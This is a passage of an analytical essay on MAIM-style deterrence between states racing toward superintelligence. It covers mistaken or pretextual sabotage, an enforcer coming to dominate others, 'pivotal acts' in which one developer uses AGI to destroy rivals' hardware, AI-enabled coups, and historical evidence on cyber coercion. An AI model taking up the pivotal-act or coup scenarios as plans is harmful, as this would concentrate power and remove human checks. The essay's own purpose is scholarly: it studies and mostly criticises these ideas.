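MAIM's proponents also describe its purpose more broadly in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, where they write that it should "maintain strategic advantage" as well as avoid escalation and hold back rivals and other hostile groups. A state could try to keep its advantage even over a rival that threatened no one's survival. This is only one sentence in a magazine article, and the next sentence is about destabilizing AI projects, so it is weak evidence that the proponents intend a wider use. But a government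 that wanted to use the capacity more widely could read it as permission.

Hendrycks and Khoja go a little further, writing that deterrence could pressure reluctant states to accept "stabilizing win-win arrangements". They have in mind verification and limits on dangerous research. But the state applying the pressure would have a large say in what counted as stabilizing, and might include terms that mainly benefited itself.

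### Mistakes and pretexts

Rehman and colleagues also worried that each side would be able to see little of the other's AI development. Mazarr quotes their warning that each would examine it "with an intensity verging on paranoia", which could result in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack.

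*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes how a state might misjudge a rival's progress. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was close to superintelligence, when it was preparing a national cloud computing service. The United States would then sabotage a harmless project, and China might retaliate. The United States might also make the opposite mistake, watching chips and data centres closely but missing a new model design that allowed China to advance with fewer of them. DeepSeek-R1 cost considerably less to develop than leading American models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said that it had surprised them.

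False alarms could outnumber correct ones even if A's analysts were quite good. Suppose, again with invented figures, that B has 100 large data centres and is running a recursion at one of them. The analysts have a 90% chance of recognizing the recursion and a 10% chance of wrongly suspecting each harmless site. On average they will suspect about 11 sites, of which about 10 are harmless. But Arnold points out that missing a real threat could be an existential mistake. If A thought missing one was more than 11 times as bad as attacking a harmless site, it would have reason to attack every suspected site.

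B can work this out too, so even though it has done nothing wrong, it might expect an attack and decide to attack first. Arnold fears that this reasoning could reinforce itself, because each side would know that the other was tempted to strike early.

These would be sincere mistakes, and they would mostly affect AI data centres. But a dishonest holder could use the same uncertainty as a pretext. Suppose A wants B to drop a tariff. A could announce that it had evidence of a recursion at B's largest data centre, say that it could not publish the evidence without exposing its spies, and privately offer to withdraw the accusation if B dropped the tariff. B would find it hard to disprove the accusation, because even if it opened the site to inspection, A could say that the recursion had moved elsewhere.

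B would also have an innocent reason to keep inspectors out. Arnold notes that spying on a rival to monitor its progress is hard to distinguish from stealing its secrets to get ahead. Outsiders could not easily tell whether a state that refused inspections was hiding a recursion or protecting its research, but A could still present the refusal as a sign of guilt.

Poor visibility makes a pretext easier to invent but also less convincing. If other governments know that A's intelligence is unreliable, they have less reason to believe its accusations, and a few false alarms would make them more sceptical. A pretext gives A's allies and its own public a reason to tolerate the threat, but it does not increase the damage that A can inflict. Arnold gives no example of a deliberately false accusation, so the danger is an inference from A's incentives, though a reasonable one. The draft treaty discussed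 earlier forbids several kinds of pretext by name to guard against it.

### Whether the race itself is to blame

Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race to superintelligence for the danger of mistaken attacks. States would have the same fears and the same poor information even if nobody had proposed MAIM.

Some of their critics partly agree about the cause. In *AGI Rideout* (2026), a RAND podcast, David Frelinger says that countries in such a race behave unpredictably because they act on expectations about the future, which leaves many opportunities for misunderstanding. Karl Mueller, his co-author on the RAND commentary, blames the belief that the first state to reach AGI will inevitably dominate the world. A government that believed this might attack its rival even if it had never heard of MAIM. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes how RAND has started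 to study the question with Breakwater, a game designed to explore when competitors might turn to cyberattacks or military force and how their beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks they take.

This reply is fairly strong against the worry about mistakes but less convincing against the argument about inspections. A state that threatens its rival's power grid to get inspectors into a laboratory does so because it has decided to rely on threats of sabotage and cannot make them work without better information. Being in a race does not by itself explain the threat, since a state in the same race could choose a different strategy.

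In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy that aims to deter conflict by making a country's AI industry more resilient. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, while each disperses, conceals and defends its own facilities. Under either plan, a state would depend less on being able to hurt its rival's AI projects and so have less reason to look for other things to threaten.

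MAIM's proponents can fairly object that concealing and dispersing facilities makes them harder to monitor, so a government that still feared domination would have even less information to reassure it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect an opaque and heavily protected race to end in panic. Mazarr is less worried because he thinks superintelligence will emerge gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one state could impose its will on the rest. He accepts that governments might become more willing to attack if a single, profound threshold did appear.

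## The concern that the enforcer could dominate everyone else

A state could attack only AI projects and still come to dominate everyone else. If advanced AI brings as much wealth and military power as MAIM's proponents expect, whoever decides which projects may continue also decides who gets that wealth and power. The danger is greatest when the enforcer has an AI project of its own.

### How each attack could strengthen the enforcer

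Suppose A can attack the AI projects of every other state and company, and does so whenever one comes too close to superintelligence. The argument that A ends up dominating the rest has five steps, each with an assumption that may be false:

1. A stops the leading rival project. This assumes that the attack works and that fear of retaliation does not hold A back.
2. A continues its own project. This assumes that nobody can stop A and that A does not choose to stop.
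3. A's lead grows. This assumes that its rivals cannot make up the lost time by stealing A's models or working in secret.
4. A's better AI helps it find and disable further projects. This assumes that rivals' defences do not improve just as fast.
5. Rivals give in to threats they would once have resisted, and A begins to demand other things. This assumes that nobody inside A's own country prevents it.

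A simple model shows when the process feeds on itself. Let *L* be A's lead in months, and suppose A attacks its closest rival once a year. An attacker with better AI does more damage, so each attack costs the rival a further *kL* months. The rival also recovers *r* months a year by stealing or copying A's work. A year later the lead is

*L* + *kL* − *r*,

which is larger than before only if *L* > *r*/*k*. The table uses invented figures, with a starting lead of six months and *k* = 0.5.

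| Months the rival recovers each year | Lead after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 13.5 | 20.3 | 30.4 |
| 2 | 7 | 8.5 | 10.8 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 3.5 | 1.3 | The rival leads |

A rival that recovers two months a year keeps falling further behind, while one that recovers four months overtakes A. Enforcement therefore may or may not reinforce itself, and nobody has good estimates of *k* or *r*. *k* would also shrink if rivals learned to protect themselves after each attack.

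Whether an enforcer would continue its own project depends partly on why it attacks others. In a 2026 essay on restraining AI development, Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives an example in which a country that rushes to superintelligence alone runs a 50% risk of human extinction, but the risk is 10% if it and its rival both go slowly. An enforcer that had already stopped its rival would add 40 percentage points to the risk by rushing ahead. If it believed these figures, it would have a strong reason to slow down too. It would not have this reason if it feared only domination by others and trusted itself to control what it built.

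Even an enforcer that meant to pause might struggle to do so. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Carlsmith expects progress to slow during a pause, since researchers would have less computing power for experiments. But an enforcer worried about secret projects could easily conclude that it had to continue its own research.

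### Restraint without a neutral referee

Carlsmith supports "building the brakes", his term for making it possible to slow AI development if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. His most prominent worry is that international restraint could concentrate power.

Within one country, a regulator can stop a company's project without any AI of its own. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft but does not build them, and manufacturers continue to compete. An AI regulator could likewise examine a company's evidence that its next system would be safe, keep the details from competitors, and permit or forbid the work.

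Rival states have no neutral party to judge whether an AI project is safe. To show that its next system was safe, the United States might have to reveal how it worked to an international body. If some of that body's staff came from China or secretly worked for it, American officials would expect their secrets to leak, perhaps to a hidden Chinese project. The United States could tolerate this and give up its lead, which Carlsmith thinks its security agencies would find very hard to accept. It could instead impose limits on its rivals and approve its own projects, which would protect its secrets but make it an enforcer that keeps its own AI while stopping everyone else's.

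This account of how the problem could arise is convincing because a government that cared about safety and distrusted its rivals could reach the same position without wanting to dominate anyone.

Carlsmith is most concerned about plans that merge AI development into a single project, or in which one country or coalition enforces the rules through AI-powered military dominance. His concern extends to democracies. He discusses a 2024 proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for a coalition of democracies that would delay its adversaries' access to chips, use AI to gain military superiority, and offer other countries a share of the benefits in exchange for their support. Amodei hoped that non-democracies would eventually join voluntarily. His proposal was not specifically about AI safety, but Carlsmith points out that such a coalition could also enforce safety limits.

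An enforcer would also need to know what everyone else was doing. Data centres and chip factories are large and few, but researchers can improve algorithms without building either. Carlsmith thinks that the surveillance needed to be confident that nobody was secretly improving algorithms would be "extremely scary in itself". He therefore puts more hope in limits on computing power, which might hold for at least a few years.

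The economist Robin Hanson expects the enforcer's reach to keep growing. In *AI pause regs look risky* (2026), he estimates that the cost of having AI answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years, with a range of threefold to thirtyfold. If this continued, a task that costs $10,000 now would cost $10 in three years, or about $370 at the slowest rate. More and more organizations could then afford powerful AI, and a regulator enforcing the same limit would have to watch them all. Hanson adds that no clear line separates AI from other software. He concludes that even rules covering only the most powerful systems would in effect require a world government.

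Hanson's figure measures the cost of using AI, so it probably overstates how quickly the number of developers would grow. The halving time Carlsmith cites implies that the computing power needed for a given performance falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year, which is still fast enough to give an enforcer many more projects to watch within a decade.

The earlier essay *AI pause will likely backfire* argued that the institutions needed to enforce a global pause would "unacceptably increase the risk of permanent global tyranny". States already restrict nuclear, chemical and biological weapons without a world government, so global rules need not end in tyranny. But Carlsmith notes that the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years because the Biological Weapons Convention had no effective means of verification. If a single secret superintelligence project could be catastrophic,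 an enforcer could plausibly argue for far more intrusive powers than weapons inspectors have.

### Turning the capacity on opponents at home

An enforcer might also dominate its own citizens. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a few people, or even one, could use AI to seize control of a country, including an established democracy. They assume AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as cyber offence, weapons design and political strategy. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who might refuse orders. AI could remove this check if it replaced them and obeyed a single leader, openly or in secret. A leader could also gain exclusive access to capabilities that nobody else could match.

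Exclusive access to powerful AI capabilities is the danger most relevant to a sabotage force. Forethought, a research organization, expects rising costs to reduce the number of leading AI projects. A project with a large enough lead could then extend it by buying more chips, sabotaging its competitors or lobbying for restrictions on them. Within that project, the most dangerous capabilities would probably remain secret, and a head of state could demand access to them on grounds of national security. Sabotaging foreign projects would increase this danger by removing some of the few organizations able to detect or resist what the leading project was doing.

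One route to a coup is to hack the country's own military. Suppose autonomous weapons have replaced many soldiers, and AI from one project designed most of these weapons, so they share the same flaws. A president with exclusive access to the best cyber tools could disable some of the weapons and take control of the rest. Controlling only some of them could be enough, because coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Forethought accepts that today's military systems are not autonomous or widespread enough for this to work.

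A force built to sabotage foreign AI projects would give such a president tools for disabling computers, a small staff used to secrecy, and practice at making damage look like an accident. It might disable a data centre that a parliament or newspaper relied on, or cripple a domestic AI company that refused to cooperate. But code that ruins a training run can't be used to command drones, so the plotters would still need other tools, or loyal troops, to take control.

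In another of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state secretly attacks the country's own critical infrastructure, blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers. MAIM would make this lie easier to believe because rivals would have openly threatened sabotage and the public would have heard that such attacks are hard to trace.

These scenarios explain how a coup could happen but are weak evidence of how likely one is. They also show a practical difficulty for any government that wants to use a sabotage force only abroad. Forethought notes that an AI system has to find vulnerabilities before it can repair them, so it is hard to train one to help defenders but not attackers. It is also hard to permit attacks on foreign adversaries while preventing attacks at home or on allies. Forethought therefore wants several people, assisted by AI, to monitor and review each use, and it wants strong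 arguments that nobody could compromise the monitoring system.

A leader determined to seize power might remove these safeguards. Forethought thinks they would help anyway, because many people would try to seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. But each additional reviewer might leak a sabotage force's plans, so its commanders would have a legitimate reason to keep the number small.

### The pivotal act

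The idea that one actor might stop all the others is older than MAIM. People concerned about AI risk call this a *pivotal act*, a single large action that moves humanity from a dangerous path to a safer one. In one common version, a developer builds a safe AGI before anyone else and uses it to shut down every other AGI project. In one attack, the developer would gain the dominance that A might otherwise build up over years.

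Andrew Critch criticized this version in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He had met at least a dozen people who seriously supported it, though he thought the leading AI companies did not. His examples included destroying competitors' data or hardware and running media campaigns to get them shut down by law. A developer might also use compellence, demonstrating a powerful threat and telling its competitors to shut down "or else".

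Supporters of such an act argue that AGI could cause human extinction, and that even if the first AGI is safe, another project will eventually build an unsafe one. They conclude that the first group to build a safe AGI should use it to destroy other projects' hardware. Critch largely accepts the premises but rejects the conclusion, because the first group does not have to act alone. Before it reached AGI, it would probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it could demonstrate to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Those outsiders could then help bring in regulation.

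Critch also argues that *planning* a pivotal act does harm even if the act never happens. When employees changed jobs, other companies would learn that a competitor was willing to invade their property. Those companies might fear for their physical safety, race harder and take greater risks. The planners would also struggle to cooperate with outsiders, and would come to distrust one another as their organization grew. If they obtained a powerful weapon, they would feel pressure to use it before their competitors could defend themselves.

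Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, such as a runaway system or an irresponsible nation developing AGI unsafely. But he thinks AGI developers should not be the ones planning to build these weapons.

One reader replied that people favour pivotal acts because they doubt anyone can persuade the UN or similar bodies to care, and added that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Critch's sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, proposes that many people and institutions each do part of the work. This would be harder to coordinate but might involve less extreme risks. According to a paraphrase in the comments on Critch's post, Yudkowsky objected that one of its examples would itself require politically unacceptable steps.

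*Pivotal acts means something specific* defends the idea of pivotal acts against broader scepticism, such as the view that heroism never makes a big difference in real life. It argues that AGI is new enough to be an exception. This may be right, but it does not answer Critch's point about how everyone else would react to the plan.

His objection also applies to states. A government has recognized authority over companies on its own territory, but not over other countries. A state that planned to stop every AI project except its own would look to its rivals much like a company planning a pivotal act. They would have the same reasons to race and would be better able to fight back.

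### If one side's defences improve first

MAIM's proponents have good replies to the fear that the enforcer could dominate everyone else, but most of them assume that every major power will remain vulnerable. Carlsmith says that "at a glance" MAIM seems dangerously unstable, partly because it depends on countries being unable to develop effective defences against sabotage. He also thinks a serious advantage of MAIM is that it could grow out of existing rivalries with less need for top-down coordination.

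The simplest reply is that an unrestrained race also concentrates power. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027, which few organizations can afford. An intelligence recursion could then widen the leader's advantage. Carlsmith agrees that ordinary AI development risks concentrating power, and adds that restraint might give countries time to strengthen their checks and balances. This is a fair answer to anyone who assumes that power would stay widely shared without enforcement.

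The case for enforcement is much weaker if A's defences improve before its rivals' do. A could then sabotage its rivals while its own project ran undisturbed, and turn a lead of a few months into one of several years, when those rivals might otherwise have stayed close behind. The case would still hold if somebody was bound to win the race by a wide margin anyway, but A would be using force to make such a win more likely.

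MAIM's proponents can also reply that several states hold the capability to sabotage AI projects, and that they check each other. If China can sabotage American projects as easily as the United States can sabotage Chinese ones, neither can stop the other and continue alone. The second step of the argument from self-reinforcing enforcement then fails. This mutual check is the most important difference between MAIM and a pivotal act, but it does less to protect countries that can't sabotage anyone. Brazil would gain little from it if the United States and China agreed on when to disable Brazilian data centres.

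Once A could protect its own project, this check would disappear, and A would be in much the same position as a developer about to carry out a pivotal act. Its rivals would probably see this coming and might attack while they still could, so even a purely defensive programme could provoke the sabotage it was meant to prevent. If the country that was behind improved its defences first instead, it could catch up without interference, and the leader's ability to dominate would shrink, at least until the two changed places.

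A mutual capacity to do harm also differs from a monopoly because it limits what either side can demand. Suppose A would gain 30 from an attack on B, and B's retaliation would cost A 100 if A had no defences. If A's defences block a share *d* of that harm, the prospect of retaliation outweighs the gain as long as

(1 − *d*) × 100 > 30.

A therefore has reason to hold back until its defences block 70% of the harm from B's retaliation. If B could retaliate with nuclear weapons and do A 10,000 units of harm, A's defences would have to block 99.7% of it. Better protection for data centres would not be enough to let the United States dictate to China. But this depends on China being willing to use nuclear weapons over a sabotaged AI project or some smaller demand, and American leaders might doubt that it is. A state without nuclear weapons would lose its protection much sooner as its rival's defences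 improved.

The best way to guard against a coup may also upset this balance. Forethought recommends that governments use powerful new cyber capabilities first to secure their AI developers, military systems and essential infrastructure. This would make it harder for a government's own officials to seize power by hacking, but also harder for rivals to sabotage its AI projects. The government could share its defences with those rivals to avoid gaining an advantage. But if the defences worked well enough, states could threaten each other's AI projects only with missiles.

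## The case that sabotage is a weak instrument of coercion

Many researchers who study cyber conflict accept that hackers can do serious damage but doubt that a government can easily turn this ability into a threat that its victim will yield to. Fears of blackmail and domination rest on the assumption that a state able to damage other countries' computers can also make those countries give in. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* makes this assumption when it describes threats to infrastructure as a powerful means of coercion.

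### Showing the weapon lets the victim repair the flaw

Under the earlier formula for coercive threats, a victim should concede only if it would lose less by conceding than the threatened harm multiplied by how much compliance reduces the chance of that harm. Suppose A threatens B's largest data centre. B would lose 100 if the attack succeeded and 20 if B conceded, and B trusts A to leave the data centre alone if it concedes. If B thinks refusing carries a 50% chance of a successful attack, it expects to lose 50 by refusing, so it should concede. If B puts the chance at 10%, it expects to lose only 10 and should refuse. The threat works only if B puts the chance above 20%.

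If A only announces that it can disable the data centre, B may think A is bluffing. A could prove its claim by describing the flaw it has found or by stopping the cooling system for a few minutes, but B would then know what to repair. Suppose B puts the chance of a successful attack at 10% before A offers proof, because it doubts that A has a weapon, and at 50% afterwards. Once B has made the repair, its estimate returns to 10%, because the weapon no longer works. A therefore has leverage for only about as long as the repair takes.

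Once a victim discovers an intrusion, it may be able to repair its systems quickly by revoking the intruder's access, fixing the flaw and removing the hostile code, steps that the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer calls relatively straightforward in an article for Lawfare. A nuclear test, by contrast, makes a nuclear threat more believable without helping anyone survive a later attack. *The End of the Gray Zone* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) repeats the maxim that cyber weapons are "better used than threatened", while nuclear weapons are better threatened than used.

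A cyber weapon can also stop working before anyone has seen it, if a routine update removes the flaw or an administrator changes a setting that the attack relied on. Bahrami and colleagues quote a 2017 warning from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, that nobody can store cyber weapons "with confidence that they will work when needed". Borghard and Lonergan likewise argue in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019) that a state may lack a suitable capability when it wants to retaliate, and cannot be sure of the effects if it has one. AI companies often replace their hardware and rewrite their software, which probably shortens the life of a weapon aimed at them.

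A could get around the problem by revealing one flaw while keeping several others secret, or by demonstrating its skill on a less important system. A War on the Rocks article explores how states might make threats with zero-day exploits, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker. It acknowledges that these make up only a small, though growing, share of cyber operations.

The argument applies only to weapons that depend on a secret flaw. A missile still works after the victim has seen one like it, and so does a remote off-switch that a manufacturer built into its own product.

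### Speed, intensity and control

Secrecy limits cyberattacks in other ways as well. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Maschmeyer compares hacking to the work of undercover agents. Both depend on getting inside somebody else's system unnoticed and turning it against its owner. He argues that an attacker then has to trade off three things:

- Speed is the time from the start of an operation to its effects.
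- Intensity combines how badly the attack affects each target with how many targets it affects.
- Control is the attacker's command over the system and over what happens when the attack begins.

An attacker in a hurry has less time to study the target, so it makes more mistakes. One that wants to do more damage has to enter more systems, or more sensitive ones, which gives the victim more chances to notice. Greater control takes more preparation and usually means attacking fewer targets. Stuxnet, which its makers calibrated carefully, took about five years to develop. The first myth that ALSSA, a US military publisher, sets out to correct is that cyber operations are quick to develop.

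Maschmeyer writes about the usefulness of cyber operations in general, but the trade-offs he describes between speed, intensity and control also explain why coercion is hard. Speed matters because a threat usually has a deadline, and if A's weapon will not be ready in time, B faces almost no chance of harm for refusing. Intensity determines how much harm B has to fear. Without control, A cannot promise that B will be safe if it complies, because the attack may spread or misfire.

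A state that started preparing years before a crisis, as MAIM requires, could avoid much of the problem with speed. But it would then have to keep its access to a rival's best-protected laboratories hidden for years, while the equipment there changed.

### Russia's attacks on Ukraine

Maschmeyer tests his theory on five Russian operations against Ukraine between 2014 and 2017, using interviews in Ukraine, leaked documents and forensic reports. For each operation he estimated how long the preparation took, how much harm the attack did and how well the attackers controlled it. He attributes four of the operations to Sandworm, a hacking group in Russian military intelligence, and thinks the same agency probably sponsored the fifth, an attack on the election commission.

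| Operation | Preparation | Effect | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2–3 months | Disrupted its computers four days before a presidential election | Staff restored service from backups within about 20 hours |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Cut power to 230,000 people in western Ukraine | Engineers restored power within six hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Cut 202.9 megawatts at a substation near Kyiv | Engineers restored power in 75 minutes |
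| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Disabled an estimated 500,000 computers in Ukraine and destroyed their data | The malware spread to 65 countries, including Russia |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Encrypted about 200 targets, most of them in Russia | The damage was temporary and reversible |

The attacks on Ukraine's grid most closely resemble a threat that a coercer might make. In the first attack, hackers sent deceptive emails to employees of three power companies in May 2014. They took another five months to reach the systems that control physical equipment, and then 14 months to learn how to operate them. On 23 December 2015 they disconnected about 30 substations, flooded the companies' telephone lines with calls and deleted data to slow the recovery. Engineers switched the equipment to manual control. The blackout affected less than 1% of Ukraine's population and about 0.015% of its daily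 electricity consumption.

Sandworm spent another year on the second attack and built a more dangerous weapon, which could in theory have caused lasting physical damage. But the hackers didn't notice that the equipment reversed network addresses when it carried out commands, so some of their instructions went to the wrong places and made no sense. The power companies had also learned from the first attack. The outage happened shortly before midnight on a Saturday, when most businesses were closed, and the Ukrainian press hardly noticed it.

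NotPetya did much more harm, costing Ukraine about 0.5% of its 2017 economic output by Maschmeyer's estimate. He accepts that it shifted the balance of power in Russia's favour. The hackers hid the malware in an update to popular accounting software, and it spread automatically, even disabling computers at Rosneft, Russia's state-owned oil company. The United States later imposed sanctions and charged six Russian officers. If Russia wanted to turn Ukraine away from the European Union, it failed, since Ukraine's association agreement with the EU came fully into force about two months after the attack.

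Russia never admitted responsibility for any of the five operations or clearly said what it wanted, so Ukraine could not secure its safety by complying. Maschmeyer also finds no evidence that Russia coordinated the operations with its diplomacy or its fighting in eastern Ukraine. Outside observers disagreed about the message. One reading of the blackouts was that Russia was warning the United States and NATO, while the political scientist Joseph Nye suggested it was reminding Ukraine of its vulnerability. Another observer thought NotPetya was meant to scare foreign companies away from Ukraine.

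The attacks are therefore good evidence that serious damage is hard to produce on purpose, but weak evidence of how Ukraine would have answered an explicit threat. The sample is also small, with only five operations by one country against another. Conditions should have favoured the attacker, since the two countries are close in language and culture, Russian spies had penetrated Ukrainian institutions, and much of Ukraine's industry used Russian technology. But in none of the five operations did the attacker increase speed alone, so they don't show what effect that would have.

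Ukraine's experience also shows that victims do not always fix security problems. All the power companies affected in 2015 had discovered the intrusion months earlier but did not act on it. The company whose updates spread NotPetya had not updated at least one of its servers since 2013. If B is this careless, A can demonstrate a weapon and still have a good chance of using it later. A leading AI company is less likely to leave a known flaw open because it has more money and expertise than a regional power company, though Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI labs as remarkably lax.

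Maschmeyer makes an exception for high-stakes competition between nuclear-armed equals, such as the United States and China. He thinks cyber operations may be worth their risks there because open force would be so dangerous. But he expects their effect on the balance of power to be marginal, so they would matter only if the rivals were closely matched and neither was growing exponentially. The two countries are roughly matched in AI if China is only months behind. An intelligence recursion would make growth exponential, which suggests that sabotage under MAIM would be most useful before a recursion had gone very far.

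### Delay without coercion

A state can benefit from sabotage without coercing anyone. Suppose state A secretly ruins several of state B's training runs, and B blames its own engineers. A gains several months, which may be all it wanted. But B sees no connection between its policies and the failures, so it has no reason to change those policies. The chance of harm is the same whether B complies or refuses, so B should concede nothing, however great the harm.

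Maschmeyer quotes Richard Harknett and Max Smeets, who are more optimistic and argue that cyber campaigns can shift the balance of power without military violence. They could be right even if the sceptics are right about coercion, because a rival whose projects keep failing becomes weaker whether or not it gives in.

Under President Obama, the United States used cyber operations to interfere with the command and guidance systems of North Korean missiles before or during test launches. According to a 2019 Cato Institute paper by the political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen, the operations demonstrated American skill and avoided escalation but did not halt the weapons programme. North Korea had a strong reason to continue, and a government that thought its survival depended on superintelligence would have one too.

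If B suspects sabotage, it may give up the project without being told to, but it cannot meet a demand about anything else, such as a tariff, unless it learns of the demand. Researchers disagree about whether B also has to know who is responsible. Blagden (2020), in *Deterring Cyber Coercion*, quotes Borghard and Lonergan's claim that "coercion in cyberspace requires attribution to be effective", and argues that it is too strong. An attack can serve the interests of several countries without revealing which one ordered it. If B's laboratory suffered mysterious failures each time it began a recursion, B could work out that someone wanted it to stop without knowing who. MAIM might produce many cases like this, because several states could want the same project stopped.

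Blagden's argument also shows why anonymous coercion is less safe for A than it first appears. Anyone who coerces B has to reveal something it wants, and B can retaliate against that interest without knowing who the attacker is. For example, B could respond to each suspicious failure by moving more of its AI work to hidden sites, which would hurt every rival that wanted the work stopped. Blagden concedes that such retaliation may also punish innocent countries and risks escalation.

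### How often cyber operations have won concessions

The Cato Institute paper also offers the broadest evidence on results. It uses the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, which Valeriano and Jensen maintain with Ryan Maness and which covers operations between pairs of rival states. The dataset counts a whole campaign with some effect on foreign policy as one operation, even if the campaign involved thousands of separate intrusions. Each operation is scored for severity and classified as disruption, espionage or degradation. Disruption is low-effort harassment, such as flooding a website with traffic. Espionage is an attempt to obtain information, and degradation is an attempt to damage or destroy part of the victim's networks.

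The dataset records 272 operations between 2000 and 2016. Only 11 (4%) appear to have won even a temporary political concession, and all 11 coincided with other pressure, such as negotiations, sanctions or military threats. Most of these 11 were long American campaigns against foreign espionage, usually aimed at China or Russia. *Cyber Compellence* (Jensen, Valeriano and Maness, 2017), an earlier study with two of the same authors, found a similar pattern for 2000 to 2014. Concessions were rare and usually followed American operations, often ones that degraded the victim's systems.

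Cyber operations may have contributed little even when coercion succeeded. The United States responded to Chinese hacking with both covert retaliation and negotiation, and in 2015 the two countries agreed to limit the theft of commercial secrets and similar economic attacks. Nobody can say how much the retaliation contributed to the agreement.

The 4% figure also understates how well cyber coercion works when a state attempts it. Of the 272 operations, 148 were espionage, which usually seeks information rather than concessions. If all 11 successes came from the other 124 operations, the success rate among them would be about 9%. Many acts of disruption probably carried no serious demand either, so the rate for attempts at coercion could be higher.

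A more basic difficulty is that the dataset counts only operations, so it would miss a case in which A privately threatened B's power grid and B gave in at once. Blagden makes a related point about deterrence, which leaves little evidence when it succeeds because nothing happens. Threats could therefore succeed more often than attacks do, although there is some reason to doubt this because cyber threats are hard to make believable.

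According to War on the Rocks, countless studies have found that coercion routinely fails, whatever tool a state uses. A fair assessment would compare sabotage with sanctions or air strikes under similar conditions, but the dataset does not include that comparison.

The figures do suggest that a state could try cyber coercion fairly safely. Only 89 of the operations, about a third, led to a cyber response within a year, and 54 of those responses were minor. A state might therefore make threats that it expects to fail, because it risks little if they do. An attack on a project that the victim considered essential to its survival would probably be riskier.

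### Caracas and the Gulf

Two events in 2026 seem at first to count against the sceptics. The first came in January, when Caracas briefly lost power as American forces entered the city in an operation against Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Bahrami and colleagues attribute the outage to American cyber operations. If they are right, the United States produced a large physical effect at a moment it chose, which Russia struggled to do in Ukraine.

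But the blackout helped troops carry out a raid. The United States did not offer to restore the power if Venezuela met a demand, so Maduro had no concession to grant or refuse. Bahrami and colleagues emphasize that the United States was far stronger than Venezuela and still needed soldiers. They add that one success does not show that the United States could repeat it.

The outage in Caracas might still help the United States coerce another country. A government that saw it has more reason to believe an American threat to its own grid. That government may not learn what to repair if its equipment is different, but if it uses the same equipment, it might be able to repair the flaw before receiving a threat.

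The demand in the Gulf was clear. Mohsen Rezaei threatened US-linked data centres to deter the White House from ordering new strikes on Iran. If no strikes come, it will be hard to tell whether the threat worked, because the president may have held back for other reasons. The threat was at least believable, since Iran had already targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March, and no software update could protect them from another drone.

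Data centre operators could ask for more air defences, but those are expensive and do not stop everything. A state that mainly wants to frighten a data centre's owner may therefore find ordinary weapons more useful than a secret flaw in the data centre's software. But ordinary weapons also make retaliation more likely, because the victim can usually see where they came from.

### Whether AI restores the threat

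The sceptics' argument depends on cyber weapons being scarce. If a state needs a year to replace each one, it cannot risk revealing any. Bahrami and colleagues argue that AI will remove this limit by replacing each exploit soon after the victim makes it useless. The state would threaten its victim with an AI system's general ability to find ways into the victim's systems, which it could demonstrate without revealing its next method.

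The earlier example shows how much this might help. B would concede if it thought an attack had more than a 20% chance of succeeding. Suppose that after B repairs the flaw A revealed, A still has several unrelated exploits in reserve and is certain to try them all if B refuses. If each has a chance *s* of working, the chance that at least one of *n* exploits works is

1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

| Exploits in reserve | Each has a 10% chance | Each has a 5% chance | Each has a 2% chance |
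|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 3 | 27% | 14% | 6% |
| 5 | 41% | 23% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% | 18% |

Three exploits are enough to restore the threat if each has a 10% chance of working. If B's own AI reduces that chance to 2%, even ten are not enough. The formula also assumes that the exploits fail independently, but B can sometimes block many of them at once by disconnecting the data centre from outside networks.

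B can also reduce the harm by recovering faster. If it could restore the data centre quickly enough to lose only 30 instead of 100, its expected loss from a 65% chance of attack would be 19.5, so it should still refuse to concede 20. Bahrami and colleagues propose comparing an attacker's speed with the victim's speed of repair. A state that attacked faster than its victim could recover might turn temporary outages into nearly permanent damage.

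Bahrami and colleagues' best evidence that an attacker can return after a repair comes from Iran, but it does not show that repeated sabotage makes a government give in. In October 2021 a cyberattack that they attribute to Israel disabled about 80% of the country's more than 4,300 petrol stations. In December 2023 another disabled about 70%, although Iran had had two years to improve its defences. The attackers said they could have disabled every station but chose not to, as a coercer might do to show restraint while keeping the ability to do more damage. Yet Bahrami and colleagues report no Iranian concession after either attack, and in June 2025 Israel resorted to air strikes.

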